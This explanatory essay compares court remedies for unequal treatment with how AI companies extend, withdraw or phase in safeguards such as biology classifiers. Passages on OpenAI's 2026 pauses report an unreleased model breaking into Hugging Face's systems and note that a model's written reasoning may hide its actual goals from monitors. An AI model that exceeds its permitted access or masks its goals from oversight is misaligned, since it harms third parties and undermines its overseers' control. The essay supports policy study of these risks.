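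The Court therefore struck down the exception for mothers. Until Congress wrote a new rule, the longer requirement, by then five years, would apply to them too, but only prospectively. SCOTUSblog's *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017) records the vote as 8–0, although Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito saw no need to decide whether the law was discriminatory when the claimant could get no relief. The Second Circuit then denied his petition in *Morales-Santana v. Sessions*, so he did not get citizenship despite winning the argument about equality.

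Ginsburg described this as the method the Court had used in the benefits cases, where it also struck down the discriminatory exception. Removing the exception in those cases meant that people who had been denied a benefit were paid, but removing it here left mothers worse off because the exception had favoured them. Whether a court extends or withdraws a benefit can therefore depend on which treatment it regards as the general rule.

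One of her footnotes discusses laws that are more like safeguards. Some American states had required employers to give women, but not men, a minimum wage, rest breaks or lunch breaks. When employers or workers challenged these laws under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, most courts cancelled the protections instead of extending them to men. Ginsburg suggested they did so because extending the protections would have burdened employers, and because some supporters of the laws may have wanted to discourage employers from hiring women. Women who lost their breaks might reasonably have objected to achieving equality this way. These cases show that courts don't always extend a protection, especially when someone else has to pay for it.

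### When a Canadian court may rewrite the law itself

In Canadian law, "reading in" means that a court adds words to a law to cure a constitutional fault. The leading case is *Schachter v. Canada* (1992), about unemployment insurance that gave adoptive parents a childcare benefit it denied to natural parents. The purpose is to stay as faithful as the constitution allows to the scheme the legislature enacted, according to the judgment, quoted in Alexi's *The constitutional remedy of reading in*. Reading in can also serve the purposes of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

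Under *Schachter*, a court should read words in only when the answer to each of these questions is favourable:

- Is the law's objective clear, and would extending the benefit serve it better, or interfere with it less, than striking the law down?
- Did the legislature leave enough room in its choice of means for the court to change them without overriding a deliberate decision?
- Can the government bear the extra cost without a change in the nature of the scheme?

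The relative size of the two groups is also evidence of what the legislature would have done. If the excluded group is small, lawmakers would probably have kept the benefit even if they had known they had to extend it to that group. If the excluded group is much larger than the group already covered, this is less certain.

The *Schachter* judges decided that reading in would have been wrong because Parliament's objective was hard to establish and natural parents far outnumber adoptive ones. Cancelling the benefit at once would have hurt adoptive parents without helping anyone else, so the appropriate remedy would have been to strike it down but delay the effect to give Parliament time to respond. By then, Parliament had already amended the law to give both groups ten weeks of benefits, instead of the fifteen that adoptive parents used to get. A legislature can equalize treatment at a new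 level, which is much harder for a court to justify.

A Canadian case from March 2026 had the opposite outcome. Quebec had excluded refugee claimants, people awaiting a decision on their application for refugee status, from subsidized childcare. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2026) explains that the exclusion discriminated against women. JURIST's *Canada top court requires Quebec daycare subsidies to include refugee claimant parents* (2026) reports an 8–1 ruling, made mainly because women do more of the childcare and so lose more opportunities to work.

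Quebec said it wanted to limit the childcare subsidy to people with a sufficient link to the province. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Supreme Court of Canada rules that excluding refugee claimants from subsidized childcare*, the majority found no rational connection between that aim and excluding refugee claimants, and ordered reading in, which extends the subsidy to them. The remedy covers refugee claimant parents in general, although the judges had found discrimination against women.

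### What a claimant gains when the benefit disappears

Many lawyers think that *Morales-Santana* was a poor way to uphold a right. In *Upstairs Downstairs*, a comparison of remedies in several countries, Uzman argues that cancelling a benefit usually leaves past discrimination in place. A court can refuse the one-year rule to future mothers, but it can't take citizenship back from everyone who already received it through that rule. Morales-Santana therefore remains worse off than people in his position whose American parent was their mother.

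The possibility of withdrawal may also deter people from complaining. Uzman gives the example of an adult who challenges a law that spares juveniles from life imprisonment. The court might respond by allowing life sentences for juveniles, which wouldn't help the adult, who may also not want to be responsible for that result. Judges may also hesitate to find discrimination. Uzman thinks the European Court of Human Rights declined to do so in *Khamtokhu and Aksenchik v. Russia* because it would otherwise have had to take protection away from vulnerable people.

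The legal scholar Michael Dorf replies that the Court gave Morales-Santana a constitutionally adequate remedy, because he had a right to the same treatment as others and the ruling ended the unequal treatment. This argument is strongest when discrimination has insulted a group as well as cost it money, and less convincing when the claimant mainly wanted the benefit, as a man facing deportation surely did.

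Withdrawing a benefit from everyone can repeat the insult of the original unequal treatment. In the early 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. The closure applied to both groups equally, but everybody understood that its purpose was to avoid integration. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Deborah Brake, in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off* (2004), argues that courts should consider the message a withdrawal sends, because some withdrawals continue the contempt that made the original treatment wrong.

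Uzman describes the Court of Justice of the European Union as following a rule that courts must always extend the benefit until the legislature acts, and warns that this rule can expand a minor scheme at great public cost. Courts that know they will have to extend the benefit may also become reluctant to find discrimination. The Dutch Supreme Court leaves politically difficult choices to parliament, which avoids the expense but can leave victims without a remedy. Uzman prefers a flexible approach in which courts weigh the claimant's need for a remedy against specific competing interests and explain their choice.

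He is also sceptical of asking what a past legislature would have wanted. If lawmakers wrote a discriminatory law because they held old assumptions about mothers and fathers, it is hard to say what they would have done without those assumptions. *Westcott* supports this criticism, since the nine justices disagreed about what Congress would have preferred for the same programme. The 1952 amendment made the question easier in *Morales-Santana*, but courts will often have no such record.

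### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have argued about whether equality achieved by making some people worse off is good in any way. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit set out the problem. He began with telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. This view implies that removing inequality always makes things better in one respect, however it happens. If some people could see and others were blind, telic egalitarians would have to accept that an accident blinding everyone who could see would be an improvement in one respect, even though nobody would be better off. Critics think this absurd, and their argument is known as the levelling-down objection.

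Most egalitarians would oppose blinding people for the sake of equality, because they also care about well-being and think the loss of sight would far outweigh the gain. The objection is that equality achieved this way would not be a gain at all.

Parfit described two views that avoid the problem. A deontic egalitarian objects to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing, such as a government treating its citizens unfairly, and so sees no improvement when an accident blinds sighted people. Prioritarians think benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, which usually leads them to help the same people egalitarians would. But they don't value equality for its own sake, so they see nothing good in blinding the sighted, since it benefits nobody.

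Larry Temkin defends telic egalitarianism in *Inequality* (1993) and later papers. He argues that the objection depends on a hidden and false assumption: one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. If the cruellest people fared better in an afterlife than the kindest, many would say this was bad because it was unjust, even if changing it would help nobody. Another counterexample comes from Parfit's own work on future generations. A policy that uses up the world's resources may also change which people are born. Later generations may have poor lives, but the policy isn't worse for any of them, because they would never have existed under a different one. The policy still seems to have made things worse.

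If Temkin is right, blinding everyone could be better in one respect without being better for anyone. He accepts this but says it would still be terrible, because equality isn't all that matters. His argument weakens the objection but doesn't show that equality has value in itself. A critic can agree that justice or the quality of future lives matters apart from its effect on particular people and still see no value in equal blindness.

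Lawyers can accept some withdrawals without taking Temkin's side. A claimant like Mathews has a deontic complaint, one about how the government has treated him, and the government can answer it by treating people alike. The two philosophical camps also agree on a great deal in practice. Neither Parfit nor Temkin would support a remedy that harmed many people for the sake of equality and helped nobody.

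### Levelling down in machine learning

Engineers can make this kind of trade without noticing. Many methods for making a machine-learning system fair reduce the gap in its performance between groups while keeping overall accuracy as high as possible. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that many of these methods close the gap by making the system worse for the group it served best, and sometimes for every group.

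A fairness constraint that refers only to the gap between groups can be met by lowering the better-served group's results. One common measure, equal opportunity, compares true positive rates, the share of people with a condition whom the system correctly identifies. For groups A and B, it requires TPR(A) = TPR(B), which holds whether both rates are 90% or both are 10%. Improving the worse-served group's rate is often difficult without more data or a better model, but a program can easily lower the other group's rate by discarding some correct results.

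Suppose a cancer screening system is used on two groups that each include 1,000 people with cancer. The system finds 900 cases in group A and 700 in group B. An engineer could equalize the detection rates by ignoring 200 of the cancers the system finds in group A. But if the system had to meet a minimum rate of 85% in each group, the engineer would have to improve detection in group B and could leave group A alone.

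| Approach | Cancers found in group A | Cancers found in group B | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 900 | 700 | 400 |
| Equal rates by worsening group A's results | 700 | 700 | 600 |
| Minimum rate of 85% | 900 | 850 | 250 |

In the second row, the system is equal by this measure, but it misses 200 more cancers than before and finds no more in group B. In the third row, a gap of five percentage points remains, but the system finds no fewer cancers in any group. If the engineer achieves the improvement in group B by making the system flag possible cancer on weaker evidence, more healthy people in that group will face needless tests. Better data could prevent some of those tests.

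Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose constraints like the one in the third row, which they call minimum rate constraints. They object that researchers rarely measure or report the harm that levelling down does, which would be necessary to justify it. They don't claim that levelling down is always wrong, but they also argue that equalizing by making people worse off can stigmatize the disadvantaged group and damage solidarity.

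A minimum rate prevents engineers from passing a fairness test simply by making the system worse. But someone has to choose the rate, and a system that meets it may still treat one group noticeably better than another.

### Applying the tests to the chat app

In the earlier example, a company's chat app has a biology classifier and its developer interface does not. For the nursing student whose question the app refused, the benefit is unfiltered access, so "extending the benefit" in the legal sense means withdrawing the safeguard. For someone who fears an attack, the benefit is the classifier's protection, so extending it means adding the classifier to the developer interface.

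Harlan's test starts by identifying the general rule. Suppose the company's safety policy promises to keep its models from helping people make weapons, and most customers use the guarded app. The classifier then applies the general rule, and the open interface is the exception. A reviewer following *Morales-Santana* would remove the exception by adding the classifier to the interface. If the company had instead promised open access to biology and added the classifier to the app after a week of bad publicity, the classifier would look like the exception, and the reviewer would have more reason to withdraw it.

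The company's past conduct helps show how committed it is to the rule. Keeping the classifier while losing customers over it is better evidence of commitment than publishing a policy. The reviewer must also compare the disruption each option would cause. If a hospital has built software on the developer interface, adding the classifier there would block some of its harmless requests. Removing the classifier from the app is technically simple, but if the company released the model only because the classifier existed, it would have to reconsider whether the release was safe. On these facts, Harlan's test favours extending the safeguard, though introducing it gradually would help the hospital.

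The *Schachter* factors are more useful when an outside regulator is deciding whether to order the extension itself. If the company forgot to add the classifier to the interface, an order would carry out the company's own policy. If the company deliberately left the classifier off the interface and relied on monitoring there, an order would override its choice of method, and the regulator might do better to set a deadline and let the company decide how to comply. Cost and size also matter. Adding 10,000 biology questions a day is a modest change for a classifier that already checks a million, but it could greatly increase the cost of running the service for a company whose app receives only a thousand.

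The levelling-down objection helps separate protection from equality. If only users mattered, extending the classifier would be pure levelling down, since programmers would lose answers and the student would gain none. Only the protection it gives the public can justify the extension. That protection is reason enough if the company would want the classifier on the interface even if the app had never existed. Otherwise, extending it just to treat the student and the programmers alike would make some users worse off and help almost nobody.

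The company could set minimum rates without requiring identical safeguards. Every deployment might have to stop at least 85% of dangerous test requests and answer at least 97% of harmless ones. The app, which stops 90% and answers 98%, would pass. If the interface failed on dangerous requests, the company could fix it with a classifier, better refusal training or another measure that worked. To help the student, the company could raise the minimum for harmless requests to 99% and improve the classifier until the app passed again.

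The same approach would work across companies. In SecureBio's July 2026 test of four leading models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest refusal rate on dangerous questions, at 52.3%. The other three could have met a rule requiring equal refusal rates by dropping to that level. A minimum of 70% would require GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 to refuse more of these questions, and would give the companies that make Claude and Gemini no reason to lower their models' rates.

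The fears about deterrence also apply here. A company could adopt its own version of the clause in *Heckler*, stating that whenever two products differ without a recorded reason, the stricter safeguard applies to both. This rule would be clear and quick to apply, but users who knew about it would have little reason to report an unjustified refusal. The student would still get no answer, and her complaint would cause programmers to lose theirs. The company could reduce this problem by promising to review, each time such a complaint arrives, whether the stricter safeguard blocks too much.

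### Where the analogy with equality law fails

The claimants in the court cases had a constitutional right to equal treatment, whereas app users generally have no legal right to the same classifier as programmers. Once a court finds unconstitutional discrimination, somebody has to end it, but a company can often leave an unjustified difference in place for years without breaking any law. It can use the legal tests to decide which remedy makes sense, but they don't require it to adopt one.

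Companies also lack the authority that makes courts defer to legislatures. A court asks what Congress would have chosen because voters elected Congress to make such choices. If a regulator asked the same about a company, the answer might be whatever cost least. The company's public promises are a better guide because customers and governments may have relied on them. Where a statute sets the safety objective, the regulator should look to that objective. There is also usually less evidence of a company's intentions. Ginsburg could point to an amendment that Congress had declined to adopt, but few companies publish the safety proposals they have rejected.

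Legislatures and companies also face different incentives. Uzman notes that legislatures have strong political reasons not to take benefits away, which gives some protection to people who depend on them. A company that loosens a safeguard mostly pleases its customers, and the people who lose protection may never hear about it, so the company may be under pressure to withdraw the safeguard.

Those people are seldom parties to the dispute. Courts sometimes decide cases that affect absent people, but the majority in *Westcott* could at least count the children who would lose their benefits, and the unmarried mothers affected by *Morales-Santana* belonged to an identifiable group. Nobody can list the future victims of an attack that a classifier might have prevented. The student can describe her refused question in detail, so a reviewer who hears only from users will learn much more about false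 positives than about prevented harm.

Morales-Santana had not asked for a stricter rule for mothers, but Ginsburg wrote that a claimant's request doesn't limit the court's choice of remedy. A reviewer can likewise take the student's complaint seriously without assuming that the safeguard should be withdrawn. It would help if someone, perhaps from the company's safety staff or an outside agency, argued on behalf of the people the safeguard protects.

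Bredt argues in *Charter Remedies* that *Schachter* paid too little attention to the retroactive effect of remedies, which is most troublesome when a law governs relations between private parties and a ruling upsets settled expectations. AI services are mostly governed by private contracts. A company that changes its safeguards from a stated date onwards gives customers time to adapt, but punishing them for earlier use would be hard to defend.

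The 1931 tax case is the closest legal parallel to a dispute between rival AI companies. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and left GPT-5.5 on sale, Anthropic was in much the same position as taxpayers who owed more than their competitors. Brandeis's practical point also applies, because it would be strange to make a company campaign for restrictions on its rivals before it could get its own product back. But the tax refund cost only public money, while lifting a restriction on a dangerous model can put other people at risk, so a regulator can't lift one merely because a competitor doesn't face the same restriction.

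## Which standard applies until the rules are evened out

After deciding to extend or withdraw a safeguard, a company or regulator still needs a rule for the time before the change takes effect. Training a classifier, vetting customers or passing a law can take months, and people keep using the systems meanwhile. This interim rule is a transitional remedy, whereas a prospective remedy evens out treatment from a stated date onwards.

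The right treatment can differ across three periods: before anyone finds that the difference is a fault, between that finding and the lasting rule, and after the lasting rule takes effect. Before the finding, people relied in good faith on the existing rules, but afterwards whoever is responsible for the fault knows about it and can usually act to end it.

### Three periods in European pension law

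European judges worked out this division in disputes over pensions. On 17 May 1990 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Barber* that workplace pension schemes could not set different pension ages for men and women. Many British schemes paid women a full pension from 60 and men from 65.

Avdel Systems, a British employer, responded by raising the women's age to 65 from 1 July 1991. It applied the change to pensions that women had already earned as well as to future work. A woman who retired at 60 now lost 4% of her pension for each year before 65, or 20% in all. Seventy-eight women brought claims. The Court of Justice's *Constance Christina Ellen Smith and Others v Avdel Systems Limited* (1994) gave a different answer for each period of work:

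| When the employee did the work | Women's pension age | Men's pension age | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 May 1990 | 60 | 65 | EU law did not require equal ages for this period, so it gave no reason to cut women's pensions |
| 17 May 1990 to 30 June 1991 | 60 | 60 | Until the scheme acts, men must get the women's better terms |
| From 1 July 1991 | 65 | 65 | EU law requires equal pay but sets no particular level |

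A man who worked through all three periods and retired at 60 would therefore get a full pension for the middle period and a reduced one for the other two.

In the middle period, the women's terms were the only valid standard because the scheme had not yet adopted another. This put the cost on the employer, which was best placed to end the period. Avdel could not avoid the cost by pleading financial difficulty, because the period was short and the scheme's administrators had set its length.

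The judges were just as strict about the period after 1 July 1991. Avdel could cut women's future pensions to the men's level, but a gradual cut would have prolonged the discrimination, so it had to make the cut all at once, which was hard on women close to retirement.

### When the interim ends

In autumn 1991, the supermarket chain Safeway told its employees that the pension age would be 65 for everyone from 1 December, and it ran its scheme that way. It did not adopt the legal document needed to change the scheme until 2 May 1996, when it backdated the change to 1991. English law allowed this because the scheme's rules let Safeway backdate a change to the date it was announced. About £100 million depended on whether EU law also allowed it.

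In *Safeway Ltd v Andrew Richard Newton and Safeway Pension Trustees Ltd* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a higher pension age could not be backdated without an objective justification. An announcement and a consistent practice had not ended the discrimination, because neither gave employees precise, enforceable rights. The interim period therefore lasted until May 1996, and both sexes were entitled to a pension age of 60 until then.

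The judges said that, as an exception, a scheme may reduce rights retroactively if an overriding public interest requires it and the change respects people's legitimate expectations. A serious threat to the scheme's finances could qualify, but the judges found no evidence of one in the file and left the final check to the English court.

An AI company could make Safeway's mistake by announcing that its products have the same safeguards while one of them still lacks a working classifier. The interim period ends when the safeguard works on every deployment it is meant to cover.

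### Waiting for a legislature

*Cresco* concerned an Austrian law that gave members of four minority churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. Markus Achatzi, who worked for a private detective agency and belonged to none of these churches, sued for €109.09 in extra pay for working that day in 2015. EU Monitor's *C-193/17* records that Austria's Supreme Court asked whether, until parliament changed the law, employers had to give the holiday to everyone or to no one.

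Until the rules were evened out, everyone was entitled to the day off, according to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-193/17 Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019). Employees who did not already have that right had to ask for the day off in advance, and an employer who refused had to pay them extra for working.

Austria was still free to choose a different lasting rule. Within weeks it abolished the Good Friday holiday and let every employee choose one "personal holiday" a year. That day comes out of the employee's existing leave, so nobody gained any time off (Eichmeyer and Andréewitch, 2019, *No additional public holiday pay for working on Good Friday*). Good Friday 2019 was the first since 1952 that members of these churches did not have as a holiday (Niksova, 2019, *Religious minorities in Austria lose Good Friday as a public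 holiday*). The Austrian Constitutional Court (2020) held that the abolition did not directly affect the churches' own legal position.

The ruling came in January and the abolition followed before Easter, so no Good Friday fell between them. The generous interim rule therefore mattered mainly for back pay, and only for people who could prove that their employer had refused a timely request. Achatzi's case went back to the trial court, which had to establish whether he had made such a request.

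### *Barr*: a stricter rule and an unsettled past

The US Supreme Court case *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc.* (2020) concerned a restriction rather than a benefit. Congress banned almost all automated calls, or robocalls, to mobile phones in 1991, but in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government or guaranteed by it. Political groups that wanted to make robocalls argued that the law unconstitutionally favoured debt collection over political speech, and that the whole ban should therefore be struck down.

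Six justices agreed that the law was unconstitutional, but seven thought the remedy was to strike out the exception and keep the ban. The political groups still could not make their calls, and debt collectors lost a permission that Congress had given them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the lead opinion, pointed to the tens of millions of people who would otherwise face robocalls every day. *Barr* resembles a dispute over AI safeguards more than the pension cases do, because the ban restricts callers to protect people who are not part of the lawsuit.

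The decision left the question of who was liable for calls made between 2015 and 2020, since anyone who received an illegal robocall could sue for up to $1,500 a call. Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that nobody should be liable for collecting government debt by robocall while the exception was in force, but that other callers remained liable. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that this would repeat the favouritism the Court had just condemned. He also thought the people in a business that had relied on the law should have a chance to be heard before that business was outlawed.

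Lower courts disagreed about the footnote. In *Creasy v. Charter Communications*, a district court held that the entire ban had been unenforceable from 2015 to 2020, according to JD Supra. On that view, no robocaller was liable for calls made in those years. Another district court followed *Creasy* in Roberta Lindenbaum's suit against Realgy, an electricity seller, over two robocalls.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in 2021. According to Justia's *Lindenbaum v. Realgy, LLC* (2021), the court reasoned that the exception had been void from the start, so the ban had applied to Realgy all along. The court relied on a principle, quoted by the law firm Severson, that statutes normally apply only to the future while judicial decisions also apply to the past. National Law Review's *Linden-BOMB! Sixth Circuit Rejects Creasy and Applies AAPC Retroactively* reports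 that the court did not consider itself bound by Kavanaugh's footnote.

Realgy also argued that debt collectors would escape liability by claiming they had no fair notice that their calls were illegal, while Realgy would have to pay. According to Manatt's *Post-Barr, Sixth Circuit Says Debt Collectors Can Be Liable*, the Sixth Circuit answered that even if this was right, it did not violate free speech. Fair notice is a good reason to treat the two groups differently, because debt collectors had relied on an express permission, while the text of the law prohibited Realgy's calls.

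### Who should bear the cost of the interim

The European cases and *Barr* both protect people who relied on earlier rules. Avdel could not cut pensions that women had already earned, and Kavanaugh would not have held debt collectors liable for conduct that was legal at the time. *Morales-Santana* also limited the longer residence requirement for mothers to future cases.

Once a court found unequal treatment, European employers had to give everyone the better terms until they evened out the rules, whereas in *Barr* the court applied the restriction to everyone without waiting for Congress. The European approach works well for pensions because delay costs the employer money.

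A stricter interim rule costs an AI company business, which gives it a reason to finish the lasting one. If all users got the laxer treatment instead, the company would save the cost of the safeguard and have little reason to hurry. This is a reason to extend the safeguard in the interim, though the burden also falls on users who had no part in creating the difference.

### Transition dates in the EU's AI Act

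A legislature can write the interim rule into the law, as the EU did in its AI Act. The duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until that deadline, two equally capable models can have different legal duties because one came out a few weeks earlier.

The Act requires technical documentation and a summary of training data, which a developer can prepare more easily while building a model than years later. This is a good reason to give older models a later deadline for this paperwork, but a weaker reason to delay protection against serious misuse, since a model's release date is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is.

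Another set of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them in a package known as the digital omnibus. They are now due to begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

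The main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, or on the two dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which give companies and the public more certainty, but the standards might not be ready by then.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies sixteen more months to release systems that will keep the laxer treatment even after the duties begin.

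The judges in *Smith v Avdel* did not accept an employer's difficulties as an excuse, but the EU's lawmakers accepted those of AI companies. One important difference is that a pension scheme can change its age limit by adopting a document, while a company can't follow a technical standard until it is finished.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI had to choose an interim rule for its own research. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

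OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already contained an interim rule. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, even if the company has no plans to release the model. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

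After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused different kinds of work for different lengths of time. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume.

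The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while researchers tested smaller ones. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new security standard. Many other Astra projects had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. A complete halt would have delayed work that might help make the model safe.

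This practice was stricter than the policy in one respect and looser in another. The policy required a halt only until OpenAI had specified a standard, whereas each paused project had to meet that standard. But the policy called for halting development, and OpenAI let some of it continue. OpenAI could answer that it had found only that Astra *might* be Critical. Some outside experts had argued in July that the company might already have passed its own limits. A written interim rule is of little use if the company can delay the finding that triggers it, so the rule should also specify how much doubt is enough to trigger it.

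OpenAI extended its monitoring at the same time. Before that, it had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and all use with tools for Astra.

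The system looks for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorized access, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting them. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pausing when unsure is a sensible default when a short interruption does little harm and an attack could do great damage. One weakness is that the system relies partly on a model's written reasoning, which research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found does not always reflect the model's actual goals.

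Other companies did not have to join OpenAI's pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. The pause evened out standards within OpenAI but may have widened the difference between OpenAI's standards and those of its competitors.

### Mistakes that cannot be reversed

The main argument for applying the stricter safeguard in the meantime is that OpenAI can usually lift a restriction that proves needless, whereas some of the harm from a missing safeguard is permanent. For example, the company could restart a paused training run but could not undo a successful attack.

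The argument is especially strong for open-weight models. A developer that finds a problem with a model on its own servers can add a classifier the next day. Once it has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies or force anyone to use a safer version.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous and *h* is the harm it would then do each week. Restricting it costs users *c* a week, the review takes *R* weeks, and *D* is the number of weeks of harm that would follow from making the model available now. Restricting it during the review is worthwhile if:

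*p* × *h* × *D* > *c* × *R*

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $1 million of harm a week. Restricting the model costs $200,000 a week, or $1.6 million over an eight-week review. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can add safeguards as soon as the review ends, so *D* is also eight weeks. The expected harm is $0.8 million, less than the cost of the restriction, so the company should leave the model available while it investigates. If the company instead publishes the weights and people use them for five years, *D* is about 260 weeks and the expected harm is $26 million. In that case it should wait for the review before publishing, even though the chance of danger is the same.

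This calculation leaves out the lasting harm a single misuse can do. One successful attack on a hospital could be disastrous even if the company blocks the next attempt. In such cases *h* may be large enough to justify a restriction even for a hosted model.

It also assumes that the harm from a restriction ends when the company lifts it, which isn't always true. Defenders who lose a model for three weeks may miss a flaw that an attacker uses to break in, and lifting the restriction won't undo that. The security experts who opposed the Fable 5 suspension made a similar point about defenders. A laboratory that loses access during an outbreak can't get the time back, and a small software firm may lose its customers before service resumes.

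Interim restrictions can also last much longer than anyone intended. Safeway took more than four years to adopt a document it could have signed in 1991. An expiry date makes that less likely, because someone then has to defend each extension.

The case for applying the stricter standard is strongest when the laxer one would allow the release of something that nobody can take back, such as model weights or a new method of attack. It is weaker when a company can see how people use a model and stop misuse quickly, and weaker still when defenders depend on the model for urgent work.

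### Four interim rules for the chat app

Suppose the company in the earlier example discovers on 1 March that its developer interface lacks the chat app's biology classifier. On 1 April it decides to extend the classifier to the interface, but engineers need until 1 June to adapt it.

The company should not penalize customers of the interface for ordinary biology questions they asked before 1 March. It can still search its records for attempts to make weapons if its terms already prohibited such attempts.

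During March the company doesn't yet know which remedy it will choose. Following the European rule on behalf of users would mean turning off the app's classifier so that everyone had the programmers' terms. That would open a second unguarded route at the time when the company knows least about the danger. It makes more sense to leave the app alone and choose a temporary rule for the interface:

- **Pause:** close the interface to everyone.
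- **Crude filter:** block questions that contain certain words. Assume that this stops 70% of dangerous requests and 30% of harmless biology questions.
- **Vetted users only:** admit customers whose identity and work the company has checked. Assume that they send 40% of the harmless questions and 5% of the dangerous ones.
- **Monitoring alone:** answer everything and act on misuse afterwards.

The interface still receives 10,000 harmless biology questions and one dangerous request a day. Over the 92 days from 1 March to 1 June, the results would be:

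| Interim rule | Harmless biology questions blocked | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alone | 0 | Up to 92 |
| Crude filter | 276,000 | About 28 |
| Vetted users only | 552,000 | About 5 |
| Pause | 920,000, plus all questions on other subjects | 0 |

Monitoring might work better than the table suggests if a few people send most of the dangerous requests, because closing an account after its first dangerous request would prevent the rest.

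Each step to a stricter rule blocks more harmless questions for every additional dangerous answer it prevents. Moving from monitoring to the filter blocks about 4,300 harmless questions per dangerous answer prevented. Moving from the filter to vetted users blocks another 12,000 for each further dangerous answer prevented, and moving from vetted users to a pause blocks another 80,000 and also stops all work on other subjects. A pause for the whole three months would make sense only if a single dangerous answer could contribute to a catastrophe. A pause of a day or two while engineers set up the filter is much easier to justify.

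The company can also combine the rules. It could filter everyone in March while it vets customers, then exempt those who pass, starting on 1 April. Compared with filtering everyone until June, this would let through about 73,000 more harmless questions and about two more dangerous requests. Monitoring the exempt accounts might catch some of the dangerous requests. As in *Cresco*, customers would have to request an exemption in advance, so a hospital that needed unfiltered access could apply in March.

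From 1 April the company knows the classifier is coming and can give customers two months to test their software against it. It should also decide what happens if the classifier is late. If the filter stays in place, the company can let the project run late. If the interface closes to unvetted customers on 1 June until the classifier works, the company loses money for every day of delay, much as Avdel did.

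## Whether misuse moves to the system with the weakest safeguards

A company can extend a safeguard to all its own products, but it can't control what other companies sell. Critics of strict safeguards often argue that they are therefore pointless, because an attacker refused by one system will use a laxer one. Criminologists call such a move displacement. If all misuse moved, and attackers lost nothing by moving, a company could withdraw its safeguard without making the public less safe, and honest users would get more answers.

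The possibility that misuse moves to the least protected system can also support extending the safeguard. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker will probably try several models, so everyone's security depends on the models within reach that have the weakest safeguards. It wants developers to strengthen those safeguards. Whether extending or withdrawing the safeguard is right depends on how many attackers switch models and how much help they lose by switching.

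### A simple model of the attacker's choice

Suppose that an attacker values full uplift at *V* dollars. Each AI system offers a share of that uplift, *u*, between 0 and 1, and getting past its safeguards costs *c* in money and time. The attacker chooses the system with the highest value of

*V* × *u* − *c*

and gives up if no system has a value above zero.

An attacker with *V* = $1,000 can choose between two invented systems. System A offers full uplift (*u* = 1.0), but getting past its safeguards costs $14,000. System B is less capable (*u* = 0.8) but costs $60. A is worth $1,000 − $14,000 = −$13,000 to the attacker, and B is worth $800 − $60 = $740, so the attacker uses B. The critics are right that A's safeguards did not prevent the attack.

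If A's developer withdraws most of its safeguard and the cost falls to $60, A is worth $940 to the attacker. The attacker switches to A, and uplift rises from 0.8 to 1.0. A's original safeguard was therefore useful even though the attacker could use a laxer rival. If B's developer instead strengthens its safeguard until the cost reaches $14,000, B is worth −$13,200 and the attacker gives up.

The result changes if both systems offer full uplift, because B is then worth $940 to the attacker from the start. Weakening A to $60 only gives the attacker a second system worth $940, so it adds no danger, as the critics say. But strengthening B still deters the attacker, so it protects the public better than leaving both systems lax.

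Richer or more determined attackers behave differently. With the original uplift figures, three attackers would choose as follows:

| Value of full uplift to the attacker | A strict, B lax | A weakened to $60 | B strengthened to $14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Uses B (uplift 0.8) | Uses A (1.0) | Gives up |
| $20,000 | Uses B (0.8) | Uses A (1.0) | Uses A (1.0) |
| $100,000 | Uses A (1.0) | Uses A (1.0) | Uses A (1.0) |

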